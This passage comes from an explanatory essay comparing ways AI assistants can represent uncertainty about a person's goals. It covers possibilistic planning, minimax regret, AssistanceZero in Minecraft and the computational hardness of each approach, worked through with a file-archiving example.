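The obvious remedy is to add hypotheses until the set probably includes the truth. With the successor hypothesis added, archiving has a maximum regret of at least 40, while leaving the files alone still has a maximum regret of 10. The regret-minimising assistant therefore leaves them alone, which avoids a bad mistake in this case. Suppose an assistant that maximises expected utility scales down its earlier probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to make room for the successor hypothesis. It would still archive the files unless it gave that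 hypothesis a probability above about 13 per cent.

But each added hypothesis can only lower an action's worst case or raise its largest regret, so a designer who keeps adding far-fetched ones brings back the paralysis of pure worst-case rules. Partial laws avoid this only where the unknown part affects all actions equally. The agent with the hot stove can assume the worst about the weather because touching the stove doesn't change it. An assistant choosing between two ways to sort photographs can't do this if either could upset the person for unknown reasons. It needs a further law that limits the harm from moving a photograph, and that law could be wrong.

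Widening the model of the person requires even more care. If the designer allows for both careful and careless people, with β at 1 or 0.1, the range for θ2 after the single archived folder is 60 to 98 per cent, so the assistant has learned something. If the designer also allows for people who systematically pick what they don't want, the lower limit falls to 2 per cent, and the assistant learns almost nothing. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a middle course, in which the model has to be rich enough to cover the person's real beliefs but doesn't have to match them exactly, though someone still has to judge how rich is enough.

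A wider set is most useful when other evidence can shrink it again. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests collecting data on how people behave in tasks where the reward is already known. For example, a company could give volunteers a goal, ask them to clear out test folders, and compare what they do with what each model of people predicts. It could then use the data, instead of an assumption, to rule out perverse models. However, volunteers who are given a goal may behave differently from users clearing out their own files.

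### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have given the same misleading human feedback to learners that differ only in how they represent uncertainty. Aryal and colleagues compared representations, but their agents knew what outcomes were worth. Hahami and colleagues describe work on combining reward models that compares averages with worst cases but doesn't control how the model of people is wrong. *MAVRL* (2026) learns rewards from several kinds of feedback and does control this error. For example, it tests what happens when the people making comparisons choose almost at random but the learner assumes they are nearly rational. However, it doesn't compare Bayesian learning with possibility measures or credal sets.

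Researchers could combine these designs to compare the representations directly. They would generate feedback with known faults, such as uneven attention or options that the person couldn't choose, and give it to a Bayesian learner, both possibilistic rules, a credal set and an unweighted set with minimax regret. The Bayesian learner should be tested with moderate priors, among others, because the trap experiment didn't include them. The learners' hypotheses would include the correct model of people in only half of the trials. The researchers would record how much each learner's choices were worth to the person and how often it asked for help.

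Simulated faults can include only the mistakes the researchers thought of. A second round would therefore need real people whose wishes the researchers could check another way, for instance by asking them, after a month of living with the result, whether they wanted to undo it.

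## Which representations can be computed and elicited

An assistant can use a representation of uncertainty only if someone can supply the judgements it requires and the assistant can plan with it in a reasonable time. Supporters of possibility measures argue that people can state a few grades of possibility more easily than exact numbers, and that a planner working with grades has only finitely many beliefs to consider.

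### Planning over beliefs

If an assistant can see everything that matters, its plan only has to assign an action to each state of the world, but when the person's goal is hidden, the plan has to base actions on what the assistant believes. Waiting a day to see whether the person opens an old file is worthwhile only if the result could change the assistant's belief and therefore its action. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a result by Rohin Shah and colleagues that makes this precise. Once we fix how the human behaves, an assistance game is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of an agent that gets only indirect evidence about the state it is in.

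With probabilities, a belief about three hypotheses is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The triangle has infinitely many points, so a planner can't store a separate decision for each. But each action's expected utility changes linearly across the triangle, so straight lines divide it into regions that each have one best action, and the planner can store one decision per region. With the utilities from the file example, deleting beats archiving wherever 4p<sub>1</sub> is greater than 4p<sub>2</sub> + 58p<sub>3</sub>, where p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>3</sub> are the probabilities of θ1, θ2 and θ3. Every further planning step and every possible observation can add boundaries, though, so exact planning soon becomes impractical.

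### Sabbadin's algorithm

Sabbadin adapted value iteration, a standard planning method, to possibility theory. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, which values a state by the reward available there plus the average value of the states that might follow. Sabbadin's version replaces the average with the pessimistic criterion:

u(s) ← max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>s′</sub> max(n(π(s′ | s, a)), u(s′))

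Here u(s) is the value of state s, π(s′ | s, a) is the plausibility that action a leads from s to s′, and n reverses the scale. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each state its satisfaction grade as a starting value.
2. For each action, look at every state that might follow and take the larger of that state's value and the implausibility of reaching it. The lowest result is the action's score.
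3. Replace the state's value with the score of its best action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes.

Suppose the assistant knows that the person wants the files archived, which means compressed and then moved. On the scale from 0 to 4, success has a plausibility of 4 at each step, and corrupting the files has a plausibility of 1.

| State | Starting value | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
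|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Compressed files | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Archived files | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupted files | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The high value of the archive spreads backwards by one step per round. Sabbadin assumes that the assistant can always leave things as they are, so values never fall. On a five-level scale, each value can rise at most four times, so the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds. Ordinary value iteration often gets closer to the answer without ever reaching it.

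The drawback is that risks don't accumulate across steps. The two-step plan scores 3, the same as its last step alone, and a plan with a hundred such steps would also score 3. Under probability, if each step had a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the files, a hundred steps would have about a 63 per cent chance of corrupting them.

The final values can also mislead. Leaving the original files alone now appears to score 3 too, because the algorithm gives that state the value of the plan that starts there. An assistant that chose its actions from the last column could put off the job forever. In *Qualitative Possibilistic Mixed-Observable MDPs*, Drougard, Farges and colleagues (2013) fixed this by recording a new action only when it raises a state's value. They proved that the resulting plan is the best one under the optimistic criterion, but thought a proof for the pessimistic criterion would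 be hard.

### Counting beliefs

Sabbadin handles a hidden goal by treating each possible belief as a state and running the same algorithm on the beliefs. With n hypotheses and k grades, there are k<sup>n</sup> ways to assign the grades. A valid belief must give at least one hypothesis the top grade, which rules out (k − 1)<sup>n</sup> of these assignments and leaves k<sup>n</sup> − (k − 1)<sup>n</sup>. The file example therefore has 125 − 64 = 61 valid beliefs.

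Sabbadin's paper first gives the number of states times the number of grades as an upper limit. That would be 15 here, so it must be a misprint. Later the paper gives k<sup>n</sup>, which is a correct limit.

The set of beliefs is finite because the min-based update produces only grades that are already on the scale. The product-based update may produce grades that aren't.

A finite set of beliefs can still be far too large to compute with. With five grades, ten hypotheses allow about 8.7 million beliefs and twenty allow about 94 trillion. Sometimes, though, the assistant can reach only a few of them. In Sabbadin's example, a robot in a small room sees only the walls around its own square. It can reach just eight beliefs, and the computed values stop changing after four rounds.

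Drougard and colleagues reduced the number of possible beliefs by separating what the agent can see from what it can't. In a three-by-three grid with two possible hidden goals, a robot that assigns a plausibility grade to every combination of position and goal has about 3.7 trillion possible beliefs. If it always knows its position and needs grades only for the goal, it has 81.

### A robot with a bad camera

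Drougard and colleagues then compared possibilistic and probabilistic planning on a ten-by-ten grid. A robot starts in one corner and must work out which of two targets, in two other corners, is the right one, using a camera that is less reliable at a distance. The probabilistic planner used a formula in which a picture taken nine squares away is right about 70 per cent of the time, but in the simulations, pictures taken from more than four squares away were wrong more than half the time.

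These errors reduced the probabilistic robot's reward more than the possibilistic robot's. The possibilistic robot ignored any picture less reliable than one it already had. The probabilistic robot counted every picture, so it often set off for the wrong target, corrected course when it got close, and then switched targets again while crossing the middle of the grid. The possibilistic robot also did better when both started with a strong belief in the wrong target.

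This is some of the best evidence that a coarse model can be more robust, because the assumption that closer pictures are more reliable held even when the exact formula was wrong. But the experiment didn't include a Bayesian robot that treated its formula as uncertain, which might have learned to discount the distant pictures. The optimistic criterion was also safe for this robot because it could identify a target on arrival and still leave. It would be unsafe for an assistant that deletes records to find out whether anyone needs them, because the assistant can't undo the deletion.

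The experiment also shows that exact probabilistic planning is computationally demanding. With only two hidden possibilities, an exact algorithm ran out of memory after 15 rounds, so the comparison used an approximate one.

### Orders of magnitude

Bonet and Pearl (2002), in *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs*, criticised possibilistic planning because nearly all states can end up with the same value, so the planner cannot tell good actions from bad ones. They kept addition and multiplication but used rough inputs. They gave each hypothesis a rank of disbelief, as in Spohn's ranking theory, where 0 means unsurprising and higher ranks mean more surprising. They turned these ranks into probabilities that contain an unspecified, very small number ε.

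If θ1, θ2 and θ3 have ranks 0, 1 and 2, their method gives them the probabilities 1 − ε − ε², ε − ε² and 2ε². With the utilities from the file example, deleting has expected utility 10 − 6ε − 134ε² and archiving has 6 + 2ε − 18ε². The assistant deletes the files, because 10 is greater than 6 and the terms in ε are too small to reverse the order. Replacing the loss of 60 with any other ordinary number would not change this choice. If the designer instead describes the loss as of order 1/ε³, the expected loss is about 2/ε, which outweighs any ordinary gain, and the assistant archives the files.

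Ranks also let evidence accumulate. Suppose seeing the person open a file has rank 0 under θ3 and rank 1 under the other hypotheses. After three sightings, the ranks of θ1, θ2 and θ3 change from 0, 1 and 2 to 1, 2 and 0. But a 40 and a 30 per cent chance differ by less than an order of magnitude, so the weak signals in the earlier example would still have no effect. Because ranks can rise without limit, the set of beliefs is no longer finite. Bonet and Pearl proved that value iteration still converges to the best fixed policy if later costs count for less than earlier ones.

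### An assistant with 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals

A finite set of beliefs helps little at scale, as the assistance game in Minecraft shows. With five grades and 10<sup>400</sup> goals, the number of possibilistic beliefs has more than 10<sup>399</sup> digits. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid listing the goals by using a neural network to predict, from what has happened so far, the probability of each type of block at each location. These predictions take 11,000 numbers, because the building site has 1,100 locations and each can hold one of ten types, including air.

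A possibilistic planner could use the same shortcut and grade the ten types at each location. That would leave about 10<sup>7634</sup> beliefs, so the planner would also have to approximate.

The network also predicts what the human will do next. The assistant, called AssistanceZero, uses both predictions to simulate the results of different actions during training. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard training method without such predictions. The best PPO version built 7 per cent of the house, compared with 27 per cent for AssistanceZero. AssistanceZero also reduced the simulated human's building actions from about 200 to 158. The researchers think PPO struggled because it had to learn to guess the goal and to act on the guess at the same time, from very noisy rewards.

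In a test of AssistanceZero with people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it in four ways, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other wrong ones.

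So probabilistic assistants can work with real people and an enormous number of goals. However, the game doesn't test caution, because a misplaced block loses one point and either player can remove it.

### Algorithms with guarantees

AssistanceZero's plans are not guaranteed to be close to optimal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee for a simpler game with many rounds. In each round, the human has a preference, which may differ from the last round's, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then learn the reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

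Their algorithms run in time polynomial in the numbers of preferences, actions and rounds. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. The guarantee holds without a prior over preferences, so efficient assistance without probabilities is possible in principle.

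A share of 63 per cent can be a poor result when mistakes are serious. If we rescale the file example so that losing needed records is worth 0 and the best outcome is worth 1, leaving the files alone is worth 0.86. For a person who always wants space, the guarantee permits an average of 0.63, or about −16 on the original scale. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also assume that the human follows a learning algorithm of their design, which few users would do, and that the assistant sees the reward after every round, which is rarely possible.

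Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which one human action can reveal the goal completely. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. The person's next block has to go on the side for shape A, but can go on the side or on top for shape B. If the robot assumes the person is working alone and initially gives A a 20 per cent probability, a block on the side raises that to only 33 per cent. The robot then builds B, and the person cannot prevent this.

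Their robot instead assumes that the person chooses actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top to avoid confusion, so the robot infers A from a block on the side. The computation time is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The method requires each goal to have its own signal, which the person can send without reducing the reward. It therefore needs at least as many human actions as goals, but Minecraft has only about 20,000 actions for 10<sup>400</sup> goals.

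### How hard the worst-case rules are

For a single decision with three hypotheses, any of the worst-case rules takes a few lines of arithmetic. Sequences of actions are harder, and the difficulty depends on the rule. If a designer knows only bounds on each reward, a planner can find the maximin policy by solving a pair of linear programs, according to Regan and Boutilier. Expected utility is also easy to maximize if the assistant can't learn as it acts, because it can average the reward functions and solve one ordinary planning problem.

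Minimax regret is harder to compute because an imagined opponent chooses both the reward function and the rival policy that does best under it. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, credit Huan Xu and Shie Mannor with the proof that the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that solves every case quickly. The problem becomes a linear program once the planner has a list of all the policies that are best under some possible reward function. Oh and Kim build this list by starting from one reward function, finding the region of reward functions in which the same policy stays best, and crossing each boundary into the next region. This takes time proportional to the number of policies on the list, which can be very large.

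Regan and Boutilier used an approximation instead. In their computing problem with 90 states and 10 actions, each regret calculation took less than three seconds, and in random tests the average error was well under 10 per cent. But the approximation can underestimate the regret, so it doesn't give designers the guaranteed upper limit on regret that made the rule attractive.

Planning gets harder still if the effects of actions are uncertain too. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves that minimax regret is then NP-hard even for a finite list of possible environments. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem, where each condition in the puzzle becomes an environment and a policy sets each variable to true or false. The policy earns 1 in an environment if it meets that condition and 0 otherwise, so it has zero regret in every environment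 only if it solves the puzzle. Giving up probabilities doesn't avoid this difficulty. The same construction makes both maximin and expected utility hard, because only a solution earns 1 in the worst environment or on average.

*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that finding the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty about each action is independent of the rest. A planner can still work backwards in that case, as in value iteration, using an equation from *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) that splits a policy's regret into the shortfall of its next action and the regret that follows.

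An infra-Bayesian belief can contain infinitely many a-measures, but Aryal and colleagues store only those that can determine the worst case, which are like the corners of a polygon. If one engineer puts θ3 at 1 per cent and another at 5, the assistant needs only those two distributions, since no value in between can give a lower expected utility than both. Updating on an observation doesn't create new corners, but a weighted mixture of ten beliefs with two corners each may have up to 1,024. Their agent handles only stand-alone decisions, so nobody knows how well the method would work for planning.

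### What people have to supply

The rules also differ in what somebody has to judge before the assistant can act. For the file example, they require:

| Rule | Judgements about plausibility | Judgements about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | two probabilities (the third follows) | gaps between actions, in one unit for all hypotheses |
| Maxmin expected utility | limits on the probabilities | the same gaps |
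| Minimax regret | none | the same gaps, or limits on them |
| Maximin | none | nine results on one scale |
| Pessimistic possibilistic utility | three grades | nine grades on the same scale as plausibility |
| Possibilistic lifting rule | an order of the hypotheses | a ranking of the actions under each hypothesis |

Designers, rather than users, must make most of the judgements about plausibility, since users usually have some idea of what they want. Drougard and colleagues explain why small probabilities are especially hard to choose. A robot looking for the exit from an unfamiliar room expects a door in a wall, but the exit might be a staircase in the middle. If the robot gives the staircase a probability of zero, it can never learn that the exit is there. Any other small number is hard to justify and can greatly affect what the robot does. Choosing a probability for θ3 raises the same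 problem, and so does choosing its plausibility grade.

Data can replace some of these judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues took the goals from a collection of houses and based their model of human behaviour on 18 recorded sessions with five people, without asking anyone for a probability. This works for common goals and habits but not for rare ones. If a habit appears in one session in a hundred, 18 sessions have about an 83 per cent chance of missing it. Designers therefore still have to use their own judgement about the rare hypotheses, including those under which a mistake would be a disaster.

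Regan and Boutilier cite the view in decision analysis that people find it extremely difficult to put precise numbers on how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. Their yes-or-no questions about whether a value is above or below a given number are easier to answer. Six such questions would narrow a loss between 6 and 600 to a range about 9 wide. But each question still involves a number or a gamble, and people may misunderstand what they should be valuing. Someone might rate "files archived" highly because they could still delete the files later. The planner would then count that benefit twice, once in the rating and once in the plan.

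Comparisons take people the least effort, which is one reason developers of language models rely on them. Even these answers can be unreliable. Wu's participants, for example, failed to notice most of the swapped choices. No study appears to have collected probabilities, grades, limits and comparisons from the same people about the same decision and then checked which answers stayed the same a week later. The claim that grades are easier to supply than numbers is therefore plausible but untested for AI assistants.

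Regan and Boutilier suggest that a program treat "I'm not sure" as a sign that the true value lies close to the number in the question. This is reasonable for someone who has a value in mind and finds it hard to state. But someone who can't compare ten years of photographs with free disk space might give the same answer, and the program would record a precise value that the person doesn't have.
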